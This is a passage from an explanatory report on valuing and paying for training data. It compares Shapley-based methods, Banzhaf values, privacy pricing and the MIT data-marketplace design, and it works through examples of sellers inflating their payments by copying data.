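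Collective bargaining is another possible remedy. If the sisters sold only as a pair, they would ask for at least 24 and the company would not buy. A pool that votes on buyers could protect its members in the same way, but not relatives or friends who never joined.

### Paying for lost privacy

A price can also rise with the amount of privacy a contributor gives up. *Dealer* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2021) describes a marketplace in which a broker trains several versions of a model, each with a different level of privacy protection, and shares the revenue among the contributors.

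The design measures privacy protection using differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes what training produces. The broker adds random noise during training, and a number called ε (epsilon) limits the size of that change. At ε = 0.1, a single record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7. Both figures leave out a very small extra allowance. More noise means a smaller ε and better privacy, but usually a less accurate model.

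Each contributor *i* asks for a payment of

$$c_i(\epsilon) = b_i \, e^{\rho_i \epsilon}$$

The base price *b* is proportional to the contributor's Shapley value. The contributor chooses ρ, which expresses how much they mind losing privacy. Someone with ρ = 0 asks for the same amount whatever the privacy protection. Contributors take part only if they are paid at least what they ask for, and the broker divides all the revenue in proportion to the amounts requested.

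In the three-person example, say the base prices are 15 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C, and ε is 1. A and C choose ρ = 0, while B chooses 1 and so asks for 15 × 2.72 = 40.8. If the model earns 100 despite the noise, A receives 19.8, B 53.8 and C 26.4. A and B supplied the same recording, but B receives nearly three times as much because B minds the exposure more, and the rule pays for that as well as for contribution.

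However, B may not be paid at all. The broker has a limited budget for data, and A's copy makes B's unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contributors who ask a lot for their privacy may go unselected. Their measure for choosing data also undervalues a selection that leaves out a duplicate. It adds up the Shapley values of the selected contributors, so a model trained on A and C would score 70%, although it is worth as much as one trained on all three.

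Buyers could get around the pricing by combining several cheap, noisy models into a better one. Dealer prevents this by charging the same or less per unit of ε for less noisy versions, so a bundle of cheap models never costs less than the better model it would replace.

The design also assumes that everyone is honest, but B could raise the payment from 53.8 to 61.1 by claiming ρ = 1.3 instead of 1, and nobody can check how much B minds. The broker must be trustworthy too, because it holds all the raw data. Noise in a trained model would not have prevented Neon's leak, which came from the servers that stored the calls. Differential privacy also doesn't stop a model from learning facts about a group that apply to people who never contributed, so it would only partly protect someone in Mina's position.

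### Fake records and the wrong sellers

Paying by the minute gives people a reason to record more minutes. Gadget Review's *Neon Paid You Pennies to Record Calls* says, without giving a source, that some users stretched out calls to earn more. The covert recordings that TechCrunch came across would fit the same motive, since a user can earn money with nobody on the line by leaving a call open while talking to someone else in the room. A cheat could also have two synthetic voices talk to each other. At 30 cents a minute for each account, 100 minutes a day would earn the two accounts $60. The daily cap applies to each account separately, so a cheat could open more accounts and might also collect referral payments.

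Signing data, as SignSplit does, shows who submitted a file but not whether the conversation in it ever took place.

Even without fraud, paying the same price regardless of quality can drive away the people with the most valuable data. Suppose half the recordings on offer are natural conversations worth 40 cents a minute to a buyer, and half are aimless chatter worth 10 cents. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, 25 cents. If people with natural conversations want at least 30 cents a minute to give up their privacy, they won't sell, and the buyer will get only the recordings worth 10 cents. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described this process in the market for used cars.

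Fake data is harder to keep out when sellers name their own price, because someone who invents data gives up no privacy and can always ask for less than an honest seller. Dealer has the same weakness, since a cheat would choose ρ = 0 and cost less to select than an honest seller.

Phone calls are also harder to check than Karya's recordings, which a validator can compare with the sentence the worker was supposed to read, because nobody knows in advance what a call should contain. An app can check for duplicates and synthetic voices before paying, but having a person check a minute of audio could easily cost more than the 15 cents paid for it. A buyer can also test whether a batch of recordings improves its model, which would reveal useless data even when it sounds genuine.

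## Data Shapley and payment by effect on the model

A buyer that tests whether a batch of data improves its model could use the same test to decide what to pay. Two papers proposed this, giving each record its Shapley value with the model's test score as the value function. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, called the method Data Shapley. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, looked for faster ways to compute these values while building a data market with a large US hospital, where analysts would pay to train models on patients' records.

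If the test is a set of 1,000 patients, for example, the value of a group of records is the proportion of those patients that a model trained on the group diagnoses correctly. Ghorbani and Zou think a record's value should depend on the task, which is right if the aim is to measure usefulness. But it also makes a contributor's pay depend on a test that the developer chooses, perhaps years after she supplied the data.

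### Estimating the value of one record

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every possible group of records, because a record that adds nothing to one group may matter a great deal when added to another.

Ghorbani and Zou avoid most of this work by sampling. Their program puts the records in a random order, adds them one at a time, trains a new model after each addition and credits the new record with the change in score. It repeats this with new random orders and averages each record's credits. Late in an order, new records hardly change the score, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the data. Once the score is within the test's margin of error of the full dataset's score, the program stops and credits every remaining record with zero for that order.

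On synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 records, small enough to calculate the true values exactly, the estimates had a correlation of 0.984 to 0.995 with those values. For larger datasets, Ghorbani and Zou compared the rankings from sampling that stopped a quarter of the way through each order with those from sampling that ran to the end, and found a correlation of about 0.8. That is good enough for finding bad records, but a payment scheme based on it would rank many people noticeably too high or too low.

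Sampling still requires training many models, and the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *N*² log *N* for *N* records. Jia, Dao and colleagues proposed group testing, which trains each model on a random group of records and uses its score to compare every record inside the group with every record outside it. The number of models then grows in proportion to *N*(log *N*)², a reduction on the order of a hundredfold for 1,000 records.

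They also proved a result that seems to justify equal pay. It applies to stable training methods, whose results barely change when a single record drops out. With such a method, no two Shapley values can differ by more than

$$2C\,\frac{1+\log(N-1)}{N-1}$$

where *C* is smaller for more stable methods. The limit falls towards zero as *N* grows, so Jia, Dao and colleagues suggest an equal split as an approximation. But the average payment falls as well, and it falls faster than the limit does. With 1,000 records, a total value of 1 and 2*C* equal to 1, the average is 0.001 and the limit is 0.0079. One contributor could deserve several times as much as another without contradicting the theorem.

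### What the early experiments found

Ghorbani and Zou first tested their scores by giving wrong labels to 600 of 3,000 messages in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photos and 100 of 1,000 pictures of clothes, and training a different kind of model on each dataset. Checking the records from lowest value to highest found the wrong labels with fewer inspections than any other method they tried. Marginal contribution did reasonably well on the flower photos, but on the other two datasets it did about as well as checking at random.

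They then used 1,000 patients from the UK Biobank, a large health database, to predict who would develop breast cancer. The model was right for 68.7% of patients it had not seen. A similar model for skin cancer was right for 56.4%, where guessing would score 50%. For both diseases, they removed patients one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. Accuracy fell when they removed the highest-valued patients first and rose when they removed the lowest-valued first. From a pool of 2,000 new patients, recruiting those who resembled high-value patients improved the models more than recruiting at random.

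High scores are a less reliable guide for choosing a whole set of records. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* reports that its own selection method, NASH, did substantially better than taking the records with the highest scores, in tests that included fine-tuning the language model Llama-2-7B. Scores can mislead when records overlap. In the three-person example, if the recording that A and B share were worth 90 and C's data 10, A and B would each score 45. A buyer who kept the two highest scorers would pay for the same recording twice.

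These early experiments showed that the scores are informative about data quality, but they used models quick enough to retrain thousands of times. Later researchers mostly kept the Shapley value and looked for ways to avoid the retraining.

### An exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour models

A nearest-neighbour model needs no training. To classify a new patient, it finds the *K* most similar patients in its records and predicts the majority diagnosis among them. Sorting the records once by similarity to the new patient is therefore enough to work out what the model would predict from any subset of them. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) shows how to calculate exact Shapley values directly from that sorted list.

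The rule is simplest when *K* is 1, so that only the most similar record counts. The calculation starts at the bottom of the list with the least similar record, which is worth 1/*N* if its diagnosis matches the new patient's and 0 if it doesn't. Each record above has the same value as the one below it if both match or neither does. Otherwise its value is higher by 1/*i* if it is the one that matches and lower by 1/*i* if it isn't, where *i* is its position from the top.

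Suppose there are three records, and the most similar one matches, the next doesn't and the last does. The last is worth 1/3, the middle one 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the most similar one −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1, which is the full model's score for this patient. The program repeats the calculation for each test patient and averages each record's values.

For each test patient, the method does little more than sort a list. Jia, Dao and colleagues ran it on up to 10 million records and found it up to a thousand times faster than sampling. An approximate version that searches only for nearby records was another 4.6 times faster on 10 million Flickr photos. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) changed the value function to better reflect the performance of nearest-neighbor models, and the new version found wrong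 labels more reliably on most datasets.

Few commercial products are nearest-neighbour models, however, and a record's value in one kind of model may be a poor guide to its value in another. Ghorbani and Zou found some evidence of this when they valued 22 British health centres as data sources for predicting ten cancers, using three kinds of model. The centres' ranking under a nearest-neighbour model had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their ranking under logistic regression, and 0.42 with their ranking under a random forest. For one cancer the correlation with logistic regression was negative.

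The shortcut also becomes much slower when contributors hold several records each. A contributor can withdraw all her records at once, so her Shapley value is not the sum of her records' values. The number of operations in the exact calculation then grows with the number of contributors raised to the power *K*, the number of neighbours. For 1,000 contributors and *K* = 5, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ operations.

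### Values from a single training run

Large neural networks are too expensive to retrain even a few dozen times. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by changing the value function. The new function measures how much each record helped the one model that the developer is training, and ignores what models trained on other groups of records would have achieved.

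At each small step of training, every record in the batch pushes the model's adjustable numbers in some direction, and the step combines these pushes. For each step, Wang and colleagues define the value of a group of records as the fall in the model's error on a test item if only that group's pushes had counted. Because the step is tiny, this fall is close to the sum of the separate effects. A record then adds about the same amount whichever records came before it, and there is no need to average over orders. Adding up all the steps gives

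$$\phi_z \approx \sum_t \eta_t \,\nabla \ell(w_t, z_{\text{test}})\cdot\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

Here *z* is the record, *w* is the model's parameters at step *t*, η is the step size and ℓ is the error. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The product is large when training on the record and training on the test item would change the model in similar ways, and negative when they would change it in opposite ways. The sum covers the steps whose batch includes *z*. Adding values across steps relies on additivity, the condition that Yan and Procaccia consider unnecessary.

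A more accurate version also accounts for how the records in a batch interact, so near-identical records share the credit. The simple version's error at each step was generally under 10%, and the more accurate version's was under 4%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, which took about four days to train on one high-end chip. They used the Pile, a public collection of text from 16 sources, after removing copyrighted works. The simple version of the method added almost no training time because it reuses quantities that training already computes. The more accurate version roughly doubled the training time. Valuing the 16 sources by sampling 64 random orders would take up to 1,024 training runs. At an average of two days each, those runs would take more than five years on the same chip.

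About 16% of the passages had negative values, although the Pile's creators had already filtered the dataset. When Wang and colleagues removed those passages and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same error.

Their most striking finding for payment comes from an experiment on paraphrase. They had GPT-4 write texts that resembled a training passage to different degrees, then measured how much each of about 320,000 training passages had helped the model predict those texts. The table gives the original passage's average rank, with 1 the most helpful. The influence function is an older method that estimates marginal contribution from the finished model, and BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the text.

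| Text to predict | One-run method | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical to the original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 2 |
| New story on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

Wang and colleagues' example for the last row pairs an original Wikipedia passage about a band recruiting musicians with a new story about a violinist who discovers jazz. They conclude that some data owners deserve royalties even when a model's output looks nothing like their work.

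The result supports paying for contribution, but it is weaker as a claim about copyright, which generally protects an author's wording and not the topic. A high rank also does not show that the original contributed much. On average, 141 other passages helped more with the new story, and each may have made only a tiny difference.

The value of a passage also depends on when it is used in training. General web pages improved results on a test of mathematical text during the first few steps, then worsened them, and finally had almost no effect. If A's copy of the shared recording came up early in training and B's came up late, A and B could receive different payments for the same data, whereas under an ordinary Shapley value they would always receive the same amount.

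The developer must also choose the test before training starts, or save copies of the model along the way and estimate the values afterwards. The original technique works only with the simplest training procedure, and Wang and colleagues used that procedure as a stand-in for Adam, which is more popular. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the technique to Adam.

### The newest work on large models

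*Data Optimization for LLMs*, a survey published in October 2026, divides current methods for large language models into faster approximations of the older scores and substitutes that need no training. One approximation calculates values on a simple classifier and transfers them to the large model. One substitute that researchers have tried is prompting a language model to judge the data directly.

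*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) estimates a record's value from the large model's own predictions, without retraining it. The researchers used the method to audit HH-RLHF, a public collection of paired chatbot answers in which people marked the one they preferred. Chat models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the labelling errors the researchers confirmed. Such an audit can identify records that don't deserve payment, but it is weaker evidence of how much the others deserve, because a model's predictions on a record may not reflect the effect of training on it.

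Two other recent methods value whole sources of data. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) covers the stage where developers tune a chatbot to people's preferences. It trains one model for each source and uses the mathematics of that stage to work out how combinations of sources would score. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) sets prices using 64 random orders of the sources and a stand-in for the full model. It stores each result to avoid training on the same combination twice.

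### Scores that change from run to run

Training is partly random because the developer starts from random numbers and feeds in the records in random order. Two runs on the same data produce models with slightly different scores, and the difference can easily exceed the effect of a single record. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) valued 20 images from a standard photo dataset five times, changing only the random choices. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for marginal contribution, so payments based on either score would be close to random.

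Wang and Jia's response was to replace the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, another measure from cooperative game theory:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value gives every group equal weight. The Shapley value gives each very small or very large group much more weight than a medium-sized one, so noise in a few scores can change the result. Equal weights make the result depend less on any few scores, and the correlation between runs rose to 0.856. The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate, because every trained model helps to value every record. The estimate for a record is the average score of the models trained with it minus the average score of those trained without it.

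Banzhaf values needn't add up to the whole sum, which is a drawback for payment. In the three-person example they happen to match the Shapley values. But if a fourth person also held the recording, its three holders would get 15 each and C would get 40, leaving 15 of the 100 unpaid. Scaling everything up to 100 would give C about 47, although C's data adds exactly 40 to any group.

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. Wang and Jia gave wrong labels to 10% of the records in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-scoring 10% as suspect. They measured detection with the F1 score, which is 1 if every flag is correct and would be about 0.1 if records were flagged at random. The Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on eight datasets and lost on four. On the photo dataset, it scored only 0.22 against the Shapley value's 0.15, so both missed most of the wrong labels.

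Other researchers try to average out the variation in scores. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) defines a record's value as its expected Shapley value across many datasets drawn from the same source, so the value depends less on who else happened to join. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, estimate both the average and the spread of a contributor's value. A marketplace could use the spread to avoid paying two people differently when the gap between their scores is no larger than chance would produce.

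The one-run method gives a single answer because it values contributions to one particular model. Another training run would have produced different payments, but there is a reasonable case for basing pay on the model that is sold, since that model earns the money.

### Records with negative values

The middle record in the nearest-neighbour example had a value of −1/6. If the model earned $120, the contributors of the three records would be due $100, −$20 and $40. A marketplace can hardly charge the middle contributor $20. If it paid that person nothing, it would owe the other two $140 but have only $120, so it would have to scale their payments down to $85.71 and $34.29.

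Professional investors might accept being billed for data with a negative value. *Computing a Data Dividend* (2019) discusses ways to divide losses as well as profits among people whose data guides financial decisions. Patients would have good reason to refuse, because their data can have a negative value through no fault of their own. When Ghorbani and Zou valued the health centres for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Its patients with and without a diagnosis were of similar ages, which probably misled the model, because age is the strongest predictor of the disease in the wider population. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that some of their negative-value passages only differed from the test text, and those passages might have helped with another task.

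A platform can also exclude harmful data before calculating payments. *Data-Sharing Markets* (Castro Fernandez, 2023) describes such a platform for consortia of organizations, such as hospitals or banks, that pool their data to train a model for their own use. If removing a member improves the model, the platform bars that member until it supplies better data. In a test with eight members, one of which had deliberately scrambled labels, the shared model was 19 percentage points less accurate without this check. With it, members gained an average of 5 points over using their own data alone.

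### From test scores to dollars

Data Shapley gives each contributor a share of the model's test score, which the marketplace has to convert into a payment. The simplest way is to pay each contributor the same percentage of the revenue, but that assumes that revenue rises in proportion to accuracy.

Suppose guessing gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time. Data from a large hospital raises this to 85%, data from a small one raises it to 60%, and the two together reach 90%. The Shapley values for the 40-point gain are 32.5 for the large hospital and 7.5 for the small one. If the model earns $1 million, the large hospital receives $812,500. Now suppose that the data and test scores are the same, but clinics won't buy a model that is less than 90% accurate. Neither hospital's data could earn anything by itself, so each would receive $500,000.

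A developer rarely knows exactly how its sales depend on accuracy, so the value function is partly a matter of choice. Diehl and Wilson measured how much such choices changed each person's pay, in multiples of the average payment. Some people's pay barely changed, but most people's was highly sensitive to at least some of the choices.

The make-up of the test matters just as much. Ghorbani and Zou valued the training photos for a model that guesses a person's gender. Only 21% of the photos showed women, but the test was balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photo with a negative value showed a man, and the most valuable fifth showed women. A test with the same share of women as the training set would probably have valued the women's photos less.

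### When the error is larger than the payment

Suppose a model earns $1 million for 50,000 contributors, an average of $20 each. An error of 0.1% of revenue, which would be excellent for most purposes, is $1,000, or 50 times the average payment.

Sampling more orders reduces the error, but slowly. Jia, Dao and colleagues cite a formula for the number of random orders that guarantees a given accuracy. By that formula, it would take about 7 million orders, each with up to 50,000 models to train, to be 95% sure that nobody's payment is wrong by more than $1,000. Cutting the error to $2 would take 250,000 times as many orders. The formula covers the worst case, in which a single record could account for anything from none to all of the revenue. Real errors would usually be smaller, but they would have to be far smaller for this method to be practical.

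Even if errors average out to zero, a marketplace that can't pay negative amounts will treat contributors unfairly in the long run. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, and the marketplace raises every negative payment to zero and then scales the rest down to fit the $1 million. Somebody who uploads useless data can then expect about $19.50, against $20 for an average honest contributor. Most of the money would go to people whose errors happened to favor them, and contributors would earn almost nothing extra for supplying better data.

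Ghorbani and Zou think Data Shapley is more useful for understanding data than for setting people's exact pay. They acknowledge that it leaves out privacy and people's personal connection to their records.

### The case against Shapley payments

Castro Fernandez argues that consortia should not use the Shapley value even when they have only a few members. The cost of training the extra models it requires comes out of what the members would otherwise receive. If the calculation costs more than the data is worth, the consortium won't form.

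His alternative trains one model on everyone's data and one more for each member, leaving that member's data out. For each test question the full model answers correctly, it splits one unit of value equally among the members whose removal would make the answer wrong. With eight members, this took 43 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method and 6 hours for the exact Shapley value. He estimated that the exact calculation for 12 members would take 10 days.

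The method that needs less computation also ranked the members almost identically across three runs, while the rankings from sampling varied much more. Its payments were close to the sampling estimates, and its rankings agreed better with the exact Shapley rankings than those from sampling did.

These results are less damaging to the Shapley value than they seem. Castro Fernandez puts the price of a suitable cloud computer at $3.50 an hour, so the exact calculation for eight members costs about $21 and his own method about $2.50. That difference is too small to matter to a group of hospitals. It matters when each model is expensive. If training one model cost $1 million, exact values for eight members would take 255 models and $255 million, though his method would still cost $9 million.

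His method also has the same weakness as marginal contribution when members' data overlaps. In the three-person example, A and B would get no credit for the recording they share, and C would collect the whole sum. He divided a dataset among the members in his tests, so the tests did not show what happens when two members hold the same records.

Defenders of the Shapley value can also point out that his comparison predates the one-run method, which adds little computation to training no matter how many members there are. But that method works only for models that learn in small steps, unlike the random forests and similar models in his tests.

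Privacy is a separate obstacle for hospitals and banks, because whoever calculates the values normally needs to see everybody's data. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) describes a prototype marketplace that calculates Shapley values with multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several computers work out a result together without any of them seeing the data.

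### Paying groups instead of single records

Valuing groups of records is the best way to reduce both the computation and the error. Suppose the 50,000 contributors form 50 groups of 1,000. The average group earns $20,000, so an error of $1,000 is 5% of its payment. If each group divides its payment equally, that error is $1 a person on an average payment of $20. The method also takes far less computation, since 64 random orders of 50 groups need at most 3,200 models.

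*Data Consortia* (2019) suggests clustering people with similar data, estimating the Shapley value for a sample from each cluster, and paying everyone in the cluster the sample's average. *Computing a Data Dividend* also considers the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value that divides the money between groups and then among the people in each group. LunaDNA could have used a similar method to set its price list. Once it had a model to test the data on, it could have valued genomes, surveys and fitness data as groups instead of relying on management's guesses.

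How a marketplace groups people affects what they earn. If A and B form one group and C another, the groups receive 60 and 40, the same totals as under individual Shapley values. If B and C form a group instead, A receives 30 and the group receives 70. An equal split within the group gives B and C 35 each, so C earns 5 less than when B was grouped with A.

Paying by demographic group would be hard to defend even if the values were accurate. Ghorbani and Zou divided patients into 146 groups by gender, race and age, and valued each group's data for a model that predicted who would return to hospital. Older patients had higher values than younger ones, women tended to have higher values than men, and racial minorities had lower values. Paying on those values would mean paying people less because of their race. Grouping by the source or type of data would avoid explicitly paying by race, but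 it could still produce similar gaps if minority patients mostly attend particular hospitals.

Group payment also weakens the incentive to supply good data. In a group of 1,000, a contributor who improves her records receives a thousandth of the resulting gain, and one who uploads careless work bears a thousandth of the loss. Smaller groups would strengthen the incentive but require training more models and leave larger errors in each person's pay.

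## The MIT design for an automated data marketplace

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) presents an automated market, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that handles the whole sale, from the buyer's bid to each seller's payment. Data Shapley only divides money that a model has already earned, and doesn't determine who buys the model or at what price.

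Sellers in the MIT design own columns of a dataset. In the main example, shops count the people walking past each minute, and a logistics company wants those counts to forecast demand for its stock. If each row is a minute, each shop's counts form one column. The contributors in earlier sections mostly own rows, since each patient supplies only her own file.

Several parts of the design work less well when sellers offer rows instead of columns. A market might have a few hundred columns but millions of rows, and the time needed to calculate payments grows at least with the square of the number of sellers. An extra copy of a column usually leaves a model's predictions unchanged, whereas ten copies of a row give that record ten times the weight in training. Column owners can also expect repeat sales, because the buyer needs fresh counts for every forecast but needs a patient's file only to train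 the model.

### One sale, from bid to payment

Before a buyer arrives, the market sets one price for a unit of accuracy. The buyer then submits a prediction task, such as its past demand figures, and a bid for what each unit of extra accuracy is worth to it. The logistics company knows roughly what a bad forecast costs, but it can't know in advance which shops' counts will help.

If the bid is at least as high as the price, the market trains a model on the sellers' unaltered data. If the bid is lower, the market first degrades the data by adding random noise to numerical columns in proportion to the gap between price and bid. With yes-or-no data, it can blank out entries at random, keeping about half of them if the bid is half the price. The buyer receives only the model's predictions, not the data.

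The payment follows a rule that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981:

$$r = b\,G(b) - \int_0^b G(z)\,dz$$

Here *b* is the bid and *G*(*z*) is the gain in accuracy that a bid of *z* would have bought. For each increment of accuracy, the buyer in effect pays the lowest bid that would have obtained it.

Suppose the price is $100 per percentage point of accuracy, the full data adds 8 points, and a buyer who bids less than the price gets a proportionally smaller gain. The table shows what happens to a buyer who values each point at $60.

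| Bid per point | Points gained | Worth to the buyer | Payment | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2.4 | $144 | $36 | $108 |
| $60 | 4.8 | $288 | $144 | $144 |
| $100 | 8 | $480 | $400 | $80 |

The buyer does best by bidding honestly. With a higher bid, the buyer would get extra points that each cost more than $60, and with a lower bid, the buyer would give up points that would have cost less than that. The market then divides the $144 among the sellers in proportion to their estimated Shapley values.

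### How the market learns its price

The best price for this buyer would have been $60, which brings in $240. At $20 the buyer gets all 8 points for $80, and at $100 the noise cuts the payment to $144. But the market has to set its price before it sees the bid, because buyers would otherwise bid low to bring the price down.

The market therefore uses earlier sales to set its prices. It starts with a list of candidate prices, all with equal weight, and picks one at random for each buyer, with higher-weighted prices more likely to be chosen. After each sale it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and raises the weights of those that would have earned more. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the average revenue shortfall per buyer, compared with the best single price in hindsight, shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers grows. Their upper limit on this shortfall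 is about seven times smaller after 10,000 buyers than after 100.

Even the best single price may earn much less than separate prices would. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which two kinds of buyer each need a different column, and the market would earn more by pricing the columns separately. They use one price because learning separate prices for many overlapping datasets would take far too much computation. The number of candidate prices must also grow with the square root of the number of buyers, and the market has to calculate what each candidate would have earned, so every sale involves training many models. This is feasible for a small forecasting model but not for a large language model.

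### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume that more noise never improves predictions, that adding copies of a column doesn't change them, that small price changes cause small revenue changes, and that bids have an upper limit. These assumptions are reasonable for columns. The design also assumes that a buyer values each unit of accuracy equally, but the market can loosen this restriction by rescaling its measure of accuracy to fit the buyer, for example so that guessing scores zero.

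The design's assumptions about people are more doubtful. It assumes that each buyer comes once and that nobody pays extra for exclusive access, although Agarwal and colleagues point out that a hedge fund might. It also assumes that buyers submit their tasks honestly, but a buyer who supplied misleading test data could make useful columns look worthless and pay less. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025), which also assumes honest buyers, argues that this manipulation is hard to do well, because a buyer who hasn't seen the data can't control the result and may push the price so low that the seller refuses.

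The MIT design assumes that sellers have no privacy concerns and sell data they already collect, which fits shops better than patients. Once sellers have costs, Shapley payments give them a reason to lie about those costs. In a simulated market in *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?*, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 8.

### Copying under a second name

Agarwal and colleagues showed that people can increase their Shapley payments by submitting copies of their data. In the three-person example, A and B hold the same recording, worth 60, and C's data adds 40. If A opens a second account and uploads the recording again, three accounts hold it and each earns 20. A's total rises from 30 to 40 and B's falls from 30 to 20, though the model is no better.

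A second copy would bring A to 45 and a third to 48. B can do the same, and if each runs two accounts, both are back at 30 and there are more models to train. C is unaffected because C's data has nothing in common with the recording. A seller whose data partly overlapped with the recording could lose money too.

The MIT remedy reduces the pay of any seller whose data resembles other sellers' data:

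$$\psi_m = \phi_m \, e^{-\lambda \sum_{j \neq m} s(m,j)}$$

Here φ is the estimated Shapley value and *s* measures similarity, from 0 for unrelated columns to 1 for identical ones. The theorem sets λ to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so each identical column halves the payment. A worked example in the same paper uses λ = 1, so each copy cuts the payment to 37% of its previous level. Halving is the mildest penalty of this form that always prevents sellers from gaining by copying, because copying can almost double a seller's pay. Without the penalty, if sixty people hold the recording and each earns 1, one who adds a copy earns 1.97.

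With the halving penalty, and assuming C's data resembles nobody else's, A and B each earn 15 without copying. If A copies, each of the three accounts has two duplicates and earns a quarter of 20, or 5. A's two accounts together earn 10, so A loses 5 by copying.

The penalty leaves 30 of the 100 unpaid even when everyone is honest, and A's copy raises that to 45. Agarwal and colleagues defend the penalty as a reward for unique information, but it can nearly eliminate payments for common data. The sixty honest holders of one recording would each have 59 duplicates and earn practically nothing for data worth 60. When there are many sellers, even mild similarity has this effect. Among 1,000 contributors whose records are each 10% similar to everyone else's, each would get far less than a trillionth of their Shapley value. This is the main reason the penalty doesn't suit people who sell rows.

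Copying can still hurt a rival. A's copy costs A 5 but costs B 10. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Data Markets*, call sellers who do this "spiteful", but the copying could be profitable. If B leaves the market, A can delete the copy and collect the whole 60.

A can also disguise the copy. One measure Agarwal and colleagues suggest is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Suppose the original column reads 9, 10, 11, and A subtracts 10 from each entry to get −1, 0, 1. Most models can use either column equally well, but the cosine similarity between them is only 0.08. A would then earn about 27 from the two accounts, compared with 15 for staying honest. The market could catch this trick by standardising every column first, but A could try other transformations.

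### Why full distribution and resistance to copying conflict

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't always pay out the full sum and also resist copying. Suppose A and B sell identical data and get half the money each. If A adds a copy under a new account, there are three accounts with identical data, just as there would be if three different people held it. Three different people should get a third each. Because sellers are anonymous, the market must treat both cases the same way, so each account gets a third and A collects two thirds.

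The proof also relies on equal pay for equal contribution. A market could therefore avoid the conflict by paying only the first person to upload, but that would be arbitrary when A and B recorded the conversation together.

The Banzhaf value, a steadier alternative to the Shapley value, gives up full distribution instead. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studied copying under several such rules and, according to Falconer and colleagues, found that the Banzhaf value resists it. The table applies each rule to the example, before and after A adds one copy.

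| Rule | A | B | C | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 → 40 | 30 → 20 | 40 → 40 | 0 → 0 |
| MIT penalty | 15 → 10 | 15 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 30 → 45 |
| Banzhaf value | 30 → 30 | 30 → 15 | 40 → 40 | 0 → 15 |
| Banzhaf value, scaled up to 100 | 30 → 35.3 | 30 → 17.6 | 40 → 47.1 | 0 → 0 |
| First uploader takes all | 60 → 60 | 0 → 0 | 40 → 40 | 0 → 0 |
| Equal pay per item | 33.3 → 50 | 33.3 → 25 | 33.3 → 25 | 0 → 0 |

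In this example, the Banzhaf value looks better than the MIT penalty because it pays everyone in full as long as nobody copies. But with three honest holders, as in the previous section, it leaves some of the money unpaid, and if the market scales up the payments to distribute the rest, copying becomes profitable again.

The proof doesn't apply to a market that knows who its sellers are, because it can treat A's two accounts as one. Karya nearly meets this condition, since it pays into workers' bank accounts. However, identity checks reduce sellers' privacy and don't stop A from asking a cousin to upload the file. A fee for each account would also help. A's first extra account earns 10 more, so a fee above 10 would deter A from opening it, but the same fee would take more than a third of the 30 that an honest seller earns.

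### Making every seller a buyer

In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek require every seller to buy as well. Each party submits data and a task, pays for the improvement in its own model, and receives a share of everyone's payments. This makes it expensive to sell copies of the same data through false accounts, because each account has to pay too.

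Suppose hospitals A, B and C each want the model for themselves, and the figures in the example are what a model is worth to any one of them. Joining raises the value of A's and B's models from 60 to 100 and C's from 40 to 100, so they pay in their gains of 40, 40 and 60. The design then pays each hospital its Shapley value under a different value function, which counts both the model's quality and each member's improvement. A and B get back 35 each and C gets 70, so A and B each pay a net 5 and C receives a net 10. If A opens a second account, that account must also pay 40. A's two accounts then pay 80 and get back about 58, so A's net payment rises from 5 to about 22.

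All the money reaches the members, and copying isn't profitable. The proof assumes that members' data complement each other. A's and B's data don't, but the result still holds here. A's copy still harms B by raising B's bill from 5 to 11.

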